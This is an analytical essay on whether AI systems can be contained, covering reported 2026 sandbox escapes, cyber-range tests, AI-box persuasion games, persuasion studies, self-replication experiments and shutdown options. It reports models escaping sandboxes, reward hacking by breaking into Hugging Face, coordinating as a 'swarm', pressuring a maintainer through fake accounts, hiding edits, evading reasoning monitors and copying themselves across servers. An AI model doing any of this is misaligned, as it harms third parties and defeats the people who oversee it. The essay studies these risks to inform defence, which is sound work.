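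Even a one-in-a-million risk of escape adds up if it applies to each run of an AI. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Over that many runs, a one-in-a-million risk each time would give about a 13% chance of at least one escape. A shared mistake, such as a weak administrator password, is worse in this respect because it stays in place from one run to the next, so every run has a chance to find it.

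The assumption that defenses fail independently is also more plausible for accidents than for attacks. Two locks rarely rust through on the same day, but a burglar who has learned to open one may quickly open the other.

### How well models can attack

AISI measures hacking ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for models to attack. In April 2026 its main test was The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take people 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, succeeding in three of its ten attempts.

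AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way through. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run without human help, and that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

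The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a security team that noticed the intrusion in its first hour could have cut the models off. An error in the set-up also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI had disabled the safeguards that make public models refuse such work, but this matters less here because the question is what a system could do if it tried.

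A company network is also a very different target from a good box. It has to let employees read email, share files and work from home, so it contains hundreds of programs that accept data and commands from one another, while a box may need only a few. Still, the result shows that models can find routes nobody planned for them, which is the skill an escape would require.

Tests on real products show where that skill still runs out. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a company that tests models for AI developers, describes challenges involving real software and hardware:

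| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult each challenge is for a model. But neither model solved any elite challenge, so a model that could take over a whole simulated company still could not defeat some systems.

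Criminals have so far used AI mainly to exploit old weaknesses more cheaply. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC noticed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks after September 2026, but found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Organisations that had taken basic security measures were still fairly well protected. This is reassuring about the models criminals can get, which are cheaper and weaker than those the laboratories keep to themselves.

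### Models that reached real systems

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all found that their models had entered real organisations' computers during security tests. In most cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. How the models got onto the internet matters more for containment.

Anthropic's models reached the internet without having to break out of their test environment. Anthropic had given them a common exercise in which a player must break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a secret. The instructions said there was no internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the environment, had misunderstood each other and left a connection open. The models found it and kept looking for the secret on real systems. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them.

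In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, which it had found in August while gathering transcripts for METR to review. It had then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. In July it had attributed the attacks mostly to the models' honest belief that everything was simulated, but it now withdrew part of that explanation and concluded that they had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. When Anthropic replayed the episode with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

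One false belief had disabled several of Anthropic's barriers at once, much as in the calculation. Because everybody thought the environment had no connection, nobody checked the connection carefully or watched the runs live. The same belief could also have defeated a later barrier, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of recklessness. Anthropic tested the monitor and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

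OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks by running programs) working in sandboxes without internet access. The sandboxes were linked to an internal service for installing software, which could reach the internet. OpenAI writes that it had "tested and validated this sandbox", but the agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and used it to get online.

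The agents also used the service as a message board, although many of them were supposed to work alone. An agent that found a way out could leave instructions for the others. By July they were dividing up the work and sometimes calling themselves a "swarm". They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, looking for the answers to a test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the breach let the agents run their own code on 41 production servers, and that they also read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI.

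The agents were trying to get a better score, and there is no sign that freedom was a goal. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Many agents already had the answer that OpenAI's grader would accept, but mistakenly treated it as insufficient. This fits Bostrom's account of instrumental goals quite well, since leaving the box served a dull and limited goal. Other agents saw the message board and refused to take part.

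OpenAI's staff made mistakes too. One team saw unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who handled the security problem in July didn't understand how serious it was. They rebuilt the service after the agents' traffic had crashed it, and the agents were online again by 8 July. The cryptographer Matthew Green adds in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) that OpenAI had not repaired a weeks-old flaw in its operating system. OpenAI was not running its usual monitoring of the models' reasoning on these tests. The company estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face.

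### OpenAI's pause and its new rules

OpenAI announced a pause in some of its training in August. On 20 September, an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the network traffic filter. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that a kill switch also failed. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October.

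By late October OpenAI had built what its *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls an "offline world", in which models train without live internet access. It also had its strongest models attack the new defences. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate. OpenAI strengthened the defences before it resumed training.

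OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the rules that followed. Training stays offline, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. If staff order a halt, a central system cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds. Copying a one-terabyte model over a connection carrying a billion bits a second would take more than two hours, so the cutoff would prevent that, but a model could still send a password or a page of instructions in 35 seconds.

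OpenAI also wants a safety case before each large training run, meaning a structured, evidence-based argument that the run is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it is hard to be as rigorous about AI, because each new level of capability can bring surprises.

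### Human error or a broken box

Human error explains some of these incidents, but not all. In Anthropic's four, people left gaps in the isolation and the models used them. Anthropic believes that none of the four would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox, while Anthropic's technically did not.

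| Case | How the models got out | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, four incidents | Through a connection that people had left open by mistake | The set-up |
| OpenAI, May to July | Through unknown flaws in a service that OpenAI had connected on purpose | The software, then the response |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Through a gap in a network filter | The filter |
| OpenAI's own attack tests, October | Out of hardened virtual machines and along new paths to the internet | Defences that OpenAI was testing |

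OpenAI's staff could have stopped the July attack earlier, but the agents escaped through flaws that nobody there knew about, in a sandbox the company had tested. If any sandbox with a flaw is counted as unsound, the claim that sound sandboxes hold is true by definition, and no escape could refute it. The claim that a superintelligence "would find a way" is just as impossible to refute.

The box that failed in July was also far from the best that people can build. It relied on a large commercial program with an internet connection. A verified kernel on a machine with no network connection would be much harder to defeat, and none of these incidents tested one. The incidents show that models available in 2026 can break out of a box built to ordinary professional standards, and that laboratories make the kind of mistake that would compromise a better one.

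A better experiment would distinguish flaws in the box from mistakes by the people who run it. Outside engineers could write down exactly what a box allows, confirm that the real one matches, and then let the strongest models attack it for a month. They would count an escape as human error if it used a setting that didn't match the design, and as a flaw in the box if it used a correctly installed program. If a model used a previously unknown physical effect to escape a box whose software had been proved correct, that would be strong evidence for Bostrom's argument.

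The trend across repeated tests would be as informative as any single result. Suppose the engineers repair every flaw and repeat the test, and successive rounds find 20, 8, 3, 1 and 0 flaws. That would suggest that the box had few or no flaws left that those models could find. The engineers should then try the next generation of models. If the new models found no flaws either, there would be some reason to think that the box was approaching the noughts-and-crosses kind of security, in which extra skill doesn't help. If they found 15 more, the earlier zero would have reflected the limits of the earlier models.

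The Zero Energy results were less reassuring, though they came from a company network where the attackers had the advantages already described. Testing with only GPT-5.6 Sol would have shown no successful attacks, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time.

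## Could it persuade its guards?

Even a box with no flaws in its software or hardware needs people to run it. Somebody reads the AI's answers, and somebody can connect a cable or grant a new permission. A proof that a kernel keeps two programs apart doesn't guarantee that an engineer will never change the settings. If Bostrom is right that one compliant person is enough, a contained AI might escape without a flaw in the machine. The guards may also hope to release the AI one day if it turns out to be safe, so an AI that wanted to escape would only have to convince one of them that it was safe.

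### The AI-box games

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to settle an argument over whether people could keep a superintelligent AI in sealed hardware. Some people thought they could refuse whatever it asked, but Yudkowsky thought it could talk its way out through a text terminal. He played the AI and one of the doubters played the gatekeeper, in a private online chat that lasted at least two hours. Yudkowsky offered Nathan Russell $10 in March and David McFadzean $20 in July if they kept him in, but both let him out.

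Yudkowsky later played three more games. In a 2008 essay, he wrote that people had begun offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, and that he won the first game, lost the next two and then stopped. *AI-Box Experiment*, a short web history, gives the final score as three wins for the AI and two for the gatekeeper.

After the first two games he wrote down the rules. The person playing the AI may lie, threaten or promise anything within the story, but cannot offer real money or make real threats. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release doesn't count, because the gatekeeper must choose to let the AI out. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until time is up and cannot consult friends. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer as proof of good intentions, the AI player can simply say that the AI has provided one, and within the game the cure is real.

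Yudkowsky's wins show that people can be confident of resisting an AI and still give in. His policy was to play only people who wanted to rely on a box and could not imagine how an AI might persuade them, and some of them gave in to an ordinary human within a few hours. This supports Bostrom's modest conclusion that nobody should be confident in a human gatekeeper.

The games are much weaker evidence about how often an AI would succeed. The five gatekeepers were volunteers who liked arguing about superintelligence, so they were not a random sample. Even if they had been, three AI wins in five games would be compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

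Nobody outside the games knows what the players said, because the rules require secrecy. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who read the winning argument would say it wouldn't have worked on them. That is probably true, but secrecy also means that outsiders can't check why the gatekeepers gave in. One of them might have done so because he or she thought a win for the AI would make people take the danger more seriously. The rules forbid the AI player to offer real-world reasons like this, but a gatekeeper could have thought of it alone.

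The stakes were also tiny compared with those a real guard would face. A gatekeeper who gave in to Yudkowsky in 2002 lost $10 or $20 and knew that nothing would happen to the world. Yudkowsky's two losses came after people started offering larger sums, which might mean that gatekeepers resist harder when they could lose more money. But with only two losses, it might equally mean that these players were more stubborn.

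Using a human in place of the AI makes the test easier for the guard in some ways and harder in others. A superintelligence would presumably argue better than Yudkowsky, so his losses are weak evidence that it would fail. It could also offer a guard a real cure for a sick child, or win by trickery. But a real guard could walk away. One commenter on *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, a post by someone who lost as the AI, says he would tell a real AI that its argument sounded plausible and that he wanted to discuss it with other people overnight. Another would give the same refusal to every offer, which he describes as "basically being bored for two hours".

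Other people besides Yudkowsky have since won as the AI. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper* is an account by a Gatekeeper who lost, and in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!* Tuxedage reports winning as the AI and proposes changes to the rules. These accounts don't establish a success rate, because players who win as the AI have more reason to write about it than players who lose.

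### Experiments with thousands of people

Researchers have since tested under controlled conditions how well language models persuade people, and until recently the results were mixed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and concluded that models can be as persuasive as people, depending on the model and the setting. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found that models could be more persuasive than people who earned a bonus for persuading, though they were ordinary online workers with no special skill.

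Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave the humans a much better chance. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, typically chatted for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI who argued for it, and then rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. The best human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, also helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

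| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's extra shift |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place. The AI still moved opinion about 40% further than they did. It also converted 48% of the people initially opposed to the proposal, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

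The AI won mostly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up, so a guard might not notice when the AI is lying.

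In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions had worn off when 2,782 of the participants rated the proposals again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate. But an effect that lasts an afternoon could be enough to get a guard to connect a cable, and he may not be able to undo that after he changes his mind.

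### Changing an opinion and breaking a rule

The participants in these experiments had little reason to resist. Nobody had told them that the other side might be lying to escape, and they stood to lose at most a £1 bonus by agreeing with it. A guard would have a rule to follow, colleagues who might ask questions and a career to lose. Moving from 40 to 53 on a scale of support for a policy is a much smaller step than disobeying an employer. The experiments show that AI is better than skilled people at persuading someone with little reason to resist, but they don't show how hard it would be to persuade a guard.

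A real case shows that a chatbot can lead someone to break his employer's rules. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, came to believe that LaMDA, a chatbot he was testing, was conscious, and he took the matter to people outside the company. In 2022 Google put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules, and days later he published conversations with LaMDA. He knew the rule and understood how such systems worked better than most people do. LaMDA was far weaker than the models of 2026, and nobody had built it to persuade people that it was conscious. But Lemoine was one of many people at Google with access to it, and telling outsiders about a chatbot is much less serious than releasing a dangerous machine.

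In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models could break into a simulated network when one of them, Claude Mythos 5, looked for a way in through the real internet. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier messages to look harmless. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model told a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair".

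The maintainer refused the code despite the pressure, and the institute found no real-world harm. AISI's *Incident Report* adds that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert, with no technical barrier if they missed something. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so this was not an escape. Some runs also had faulty instructions that seemed to rule out the intended solution. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs.

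One refusal is weak evidence of how a patient AI would fare with someone it talked to every day. The maintainer was dealing with unknown accounts asking for a favour, which is when people are most suspicious. A guard in a laboratory might have received two years of good advice from the AI before it asked for anything. Still, the case is some evidence against the idea that people are easily swayed, since an ordinary person who had not prepared for an AI resisted one of the strongest models of its time.

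The follow-up experiments are more troubling for anyone who hopes to guard an AI by questioning it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The more they added, the more often the model said, when asked, that an attack would harm someone real. It still attacked in every run they observed. Even when they added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would do harm. A guard who asked such a model whether its plan was acceptable could therefore get a sensible answer and learn very little about what it would do next.

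### More guards, fewer words

The simplest defence is to let no single person release the AI. Suppose ten people guard it, and it has a 2% chance of persuading each of them. If any one of them can release it, it has about an 18% chance of getting out. If two have to agree, the chance falls to about 1.6%. Yudkowsky suggested testing committees of gatekeepers in 2002, but said he didn't have time to do it himself.

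The calculation assumes that each guard decides independently, but guards who work together seldom do. A guard whom the AI had persuaded would argue its case to the others, who would trust him more than they trusted the AI. The laboratory could reduce this risk by having one guard only read the transcripts, and by keeping that guard's name from the AI and the other guards. The AI could not then study that guard or answer his doubts. Replacing some guards with other AIs would not clearly help, because in the July incident Mythos 5 also wrote hidden instructions intended to trick AI coding assistants.

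Restricting an AI to narrow answers would reduce the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. An AI that can reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" cannot fit 37 claims into a conversation. Even a limit of about 50 words every minute and a half removed the AI's lead over the coached debaters. But the AI still persuaded as well as some of the best debaters in the world, and a cleverer system might do more with the same 50 words. Such a limit would also make the AI much less useful for long tasks such as writing software.

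Persuasion may also have a ceiling. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would do little better at it than trained people. The 2026 results make that prediction look doubtful for chats at full speed, but they also suggest that reading time limits an AI that persuades by volume. In a typical conversation the AI wrote about 1,900 words, which take eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute. That is already more than half of a 14-minute chat, so an AI that wrote much more would soon exceed what the person has time to read.

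It might still choose better arguments. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Using larger models and tailoring messages to the individual had smaller effects. So scale alone may not make an AI irresistibly persuasive, but the gain from training shows that the models had not reached a ceiling in 2025. These experiments involved a single short conversation with a stranger, whereas an AI in a box might have months to learn what persuades each guard.

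Researchers could study rule-breaking more directly by hiring people as guards, explaining the danger, and promising them a month's pay for keeping a harmless program switched off. A model would then spend a week trying to change their minds. Researchers would learn more by comparing how many guards gave in to the model with how many gave in to a skilled human than by running another hundred secret games. They could repeat the test with each new generation of models to see whether training and experience were keeping the guards ahead of the models.

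### Opening the box without being asked

An AI that people find useful may not have to persuade anyone. Suppose a laboratory's AI writes 200 pieces of code a day and a guard spends two minutes checking each one, which takes almost seven hours. After six months without a serious problem, a manager will probably decide that the guard need check only one in ten, and later that the AI can install the code itself. Each decision saves money and looks reasonable on the evidence. A treacherous AI could gain this access without asking for it, just by doing its job well and waiting.

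Competition adds to the temptation to loosen an AI's limits. One commenter on *ai box experiment are people still interested* argues that whoever boxes an AI less tightly will probably have the more effective AI, so people will keep loosening the limits until one of them allows an escape. This seems more likely than an AI talking its way past a gatekeeper. In a mild example, the institute gave its own test models internet access so that they could download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. The models in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) persuaded nobody either, since a misconfiguration had already connected them.

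Training guards to resist manipulation doesn't keep an AI's limits from being loosened, because the people who loosen them usually aren't the guards and don't think they are releasing anything. A laboratory could decide in advance what evidence would justify each new permission, and have someone with no deadline to meet judge whether it had that evidence. It would also have to refuse to accept the AI's record of good behaviour as sufficient evidence, which will be hardest when that record is excellent and a competitor has already stopped checking.

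## Could an escaped system be shut down?

An AI that gets past its box and its guards still runs on somebody's computers, and those computers need power. In a July 2014 review of Bostrom's book, the science writer Brian Clegg called it a "magnificent conception" but complained that it more or less assumed that nobody could restrain such an AI. He wanted more about ways to pull the plug by hand, "if necessary by shutting down the power station".

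Kevin Kelly would rather reprogram an escaped system than shut it down. In *Why I Don’t Worry About a Super AI*, on his blog The Technium, he argues that AI is improving steadily but not exponentially, so people will have decades to correct it. He also thinks an AI is unlikely to prevent people from altering it. In his view, engineers have no reason to build a program that nobody can alter, and a system that nobody could hack would be an incredible achievement. He also can't see what an AI would gain from being unalterable.

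Bostrom's account of goals does explain what an AI would gain, which is protection for the goals it already has. An escaped AI also wouldn't need a perfect defence against reprogramming, because its makers could reprogram only the copy they still had, not one running on a rented server abroad. And a timescale of decades looks optimistic now that METR has estimated a twofold speed-up in AI progress. But Kelly's point about hacking is a good one, because the escaped copy would be running on ordinary computers with ordinary flaws that people could try to exploit.

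### What an escaped system needs

An AI needs chips, electricity, network links if it is to act beyond one building, and people to keep everything working.

| What it needs | Who controls it | How people could take it away | How the AI might keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Mostly a few large technology companies | End the rental or switch off the servers | Rent under a false name, or use machines whose owners aren't paying attention |
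| Electricity | Power companies and the data centre's owner | Cut the supply and stop the backup generators | Run copies in other places |
| Network links | Internet providers, cable owners and governments | Disconnect a building or a country | Use other routes, or work offline |
| Maintenance | Technicians and their employers | Stop repairing the machines | Pay or deceive people, or use robots |

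Shutting down a power station would not immediately stop a large data centre, which usually has batteries and diesel generators with enough fuel for a day or so. The owner can easily switch those off too, but it is harder to know which building to cut off. People who knew that would not need to touch the power station. Otherwise, they might have to guess and black out a whole region.

Computers also break down. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, problems interrupted the job 419 times in 54 days, mostly because of faulty hardware. Suppose 5% of chips fail each year and nobody replaces them. A server with eight chips then has about a 66% chance of getting through one year without losing any, and a 13% chance of getting through five. Spare chips would help for a while, but to outlast human cooperation, an AI would eventually need robots to do repairs and factories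 to make new chips. Until then it would need people, though they wouldn't have to know they were helping, since a technician who replaces a faulty chip seldom knows what was running on it.

### A few copies or a million

Suppose the escaped AI is a language model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learned in training), each taking up one byte. The model then needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. One common type of AI chip has 141 gigabytes, so a copy fits on eight of them, with about 128 gigabytes left for whatever it is working on. A server with eight of these chips draws about 10 kilowatts.

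| Copies running | Accelerators | Power | Rent for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 kilowatts | $210,000 |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 10 megawatts | $210 million |
| 1,000,000 | 8 million | 10 gigawatts | $210 billion |

The rents are based on a price of $3 an hour for each accelerator. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives similar cloud prices for slightly older chips.

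One copy would be easy to overlook in a data centre with thousands of similar servers, but a million copies would use about as much electricity as ten large nuclear reactors produce. They would occupy eight million expensive chips, whose owners would investigate who was using them. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, also expects that people could easily detect a current large model spreading in secret, but adds that better hardware and algorithms may change this.

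The example somewhat exaggerates the difficulty, because one loaded copy can work on several tasks at once. If each server did the work of 20 people, a million workers would need only 400,000 accelerators and about 500 megawatts, which is still a very large data centre. An AI that paid for computing time through an ordinary-looking company would be harder to spot than one that stole it, but it would first have to earn the money. Three million dollars would rent enough computing to run about 14 copies for a year.

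A stored copy is much easier to hide than a running one. A thousand gigabytes fit on a pocket-sized disk, so switching off every running copy would not necessarily get rid of the AI. But a stored copy can do nothing until a person or another program starts it.

The more copies the AI needs, the more reassuring this is. An AI no cleverer than people would need many copies to threaten humanity, as in Karnofsky's scenario, and would have trouble hiding so many. A superintelligence might be a threat with only a dozen, but each copy might need far more than eight accelerators, since nobody knows how much hardware a superintelligence requires.

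### Can models copy themselves?

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, breaks self-copying into smaller tasks, such as buying computing power or passing the identity checks of a financial service. On 11 of these tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at setting up a copy and keeping access to the computer it ran on. AISI thought the models were unlikely to copy themselves successfully in real conditions, where they would have to complete all the steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

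In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade told models to break into a server, copy over a language model and the software needed to run it, and start the copied model. The open model Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of the attempts it didn't refuse. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. The Claude models copied an open Qwen model, though, because they had no access to their own parameters. To escape this way, a Claude model would first have to steal its parameters from Anthropic.

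The copies could also make further copies. In one run, after a single instruction, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped it.

Whether such a chain would keep going depends on how quickly people remove the copies. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and a copy makes $n$ attempts before someone removes it, it leaves on average

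$$R = pn$$

new copies. The population grows if $R$ is above 1 and dies out if it stays below 1, as with an infectious disease. At a success rate of 6%, which is what a larger Qwen model achieved on the third link of a chain, each copy would need about 17 attempts to replace itself. At 33% it would need about three, and at 81% fewer than two. A successful copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, whereas companies typically need ten days to discover an intruder. So people don't have to catch every copy at the same moment, but they would have to catch them much faster than they usually catch hackers.

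These success rates overstate how often a model would succeed in the real world. Each target had one simple flaw and no defences, and the model knew where to find it. Few servers on the internet have suitable chips, and Air and colleagues expect finding vulnerable ones to be the main obstacle.

Smaller models might not need such servers. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report experiments at Anthropic with cheap household devices, such as television boxes. A model with nine billion parameters got a language model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps of self-copying but made mistakes when combining them. According to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), stronger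 models managed the whole process, although Anthropic had removed some security steps from the tests. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their usual rate.

They estimate that such a population might take days to double, and note that it would have no central point to shut off. If it doubled every three days, one copy would become a million in about two months. If it still grew at that rate but owners and security companies meanwhile removed half the copies every two days, the population would halve every six days, and a million copies would take about four months to disappear.

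A million copies of a small model would be a serious nuisance but not a superintelligence. The Conficker worm, an ordinary malicious program from 2008, infected millions of computers and survived on many of them for years after security teams had stopped its creators from using it. People could likewise keep an escaped AI from doing much even if they failed to wipe it out. The danger would grow if the copies could work together on hard problems, or if much better models could run on cheap devices.

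### Drastic measures

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three measures a government might take against an AI that had already spread around the world. He considered only measures that might work worldwide and that the United States might take quickly and alone. He also assumed a very strong opponent that could survive without people to maintain it.

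The first measure is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. The electromagnetic pulse from each explosion could damage electronics below by causing voltage surges. But the strongest part of a pulse would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. A building with metal walls can cut the strength of the pulse to a tenth, so data centres might survive while the power grid around them failed. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer doubts that this measure is viable.

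The second option is to shut down the global internet. The largest network companies could stop telling other networks how to reach them, which would make most of the internet unreachable, but many of these companies are outside the United States. Another way is to disable the central servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations, nine of them American, run these servers. Disabling them would cause little trouble for about a day, because other computers keep copies of the addresses. An AI might also bypass the system by using the numerical addresses directly. Governments could also disconnect the main cables and the buildings where networks meet. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest buildings and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

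Any of these would badly disrupt banking, emergency services and other essential systems. Even a complete shutdown would only stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. People would still have to find and delete those copies, and organise the search without the internet.

Governments have shut down the internet in single countries. In January 2011, during mass protests, Egypt's main providers withdrew about 3,500 routes to their networks within minutes, on government orders. Most of the country stayed offline for about five days, though one provider kept working for several of them. The OECD estimated the cost at around $90 million. In November 2019 Iran took about a day to cut off nearly all its international traffic, and kept it off for about a week. Some banks and other local services kept running on a domestic network. So a government can isolate most of a country fairly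 quickly if it controls the providers. Nobody has tried this with many countries at once, or against an opponent looking for ways around it. The Iranian case also shows that a country can reduce the harm from a shutdown by preparing for it, though an AI already on the domestic network could keep running there.

Vermeer's third measure is to fight the rogue AI with specialised AI tools. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the rogue AI's computers and use up the processing power. A "hunter/killer" AI would find copies of the rogue AI and delete them. The hunter's makers could run it on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have only the computers it could steal. But a hunter with enough freedom to win might also be hard to control. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two measures, but calls them highly speculative.

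Vermeer concludes that the existing options are unlikely to be reliable, and that governments should plan together before a crisis and try to prevent one. This weakens the hope of stopping an AI at the last moment. It is much less relevant to Clegg's proposal, because Vermeer left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. He recommends these over nuclear explosions if people know where the AI is.

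Officials may not know that an AI is responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to find out who was behind it. Officials who wrongly blamed a foreign government might spend the first week preparing to retaliate while the AI kept spreading.

### Data centres as targets

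Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if one country seemed about to gain a decisive advantage from AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might start with spying and secret cyberattacks that spoiled the training, and go as far as bombing the data centres, which bears on how easily people could stop an AI in a known building. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

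If sabotage is as easy as they say, an AI in a large data centre is very exposed. The building can't move, satellites can see it, and it depends on cooling equipment and transformers that may take months to replace. A hostile government would need hackers or missiles to disable it, but the host government could send the police. Such buildings can also be fragile. In September 2025, a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, knocked out more than 600 public systems, some of which took weeks to restore.

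This supports Clegg, but only while the AI is somewhere people can find it. Sabotage would do little against copies scattered over thousands of ordinary servers. The threat of sabotage might even make an AI harder to stop, because countries that feared an attack would have reason to hide their data centres, spread the work over many sites and build private power stations. A clumsy cyberattack might also disable the monitors keeping an AI contained.

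### Switches that people could build in advance

The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face operated on the internet unchecked for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. But they were running on OpenAI's own computers, so the company could stop them without searching for copies. OpenAI has since built a faster way to halt its models, though it can't use this on a copy running elsewhere.

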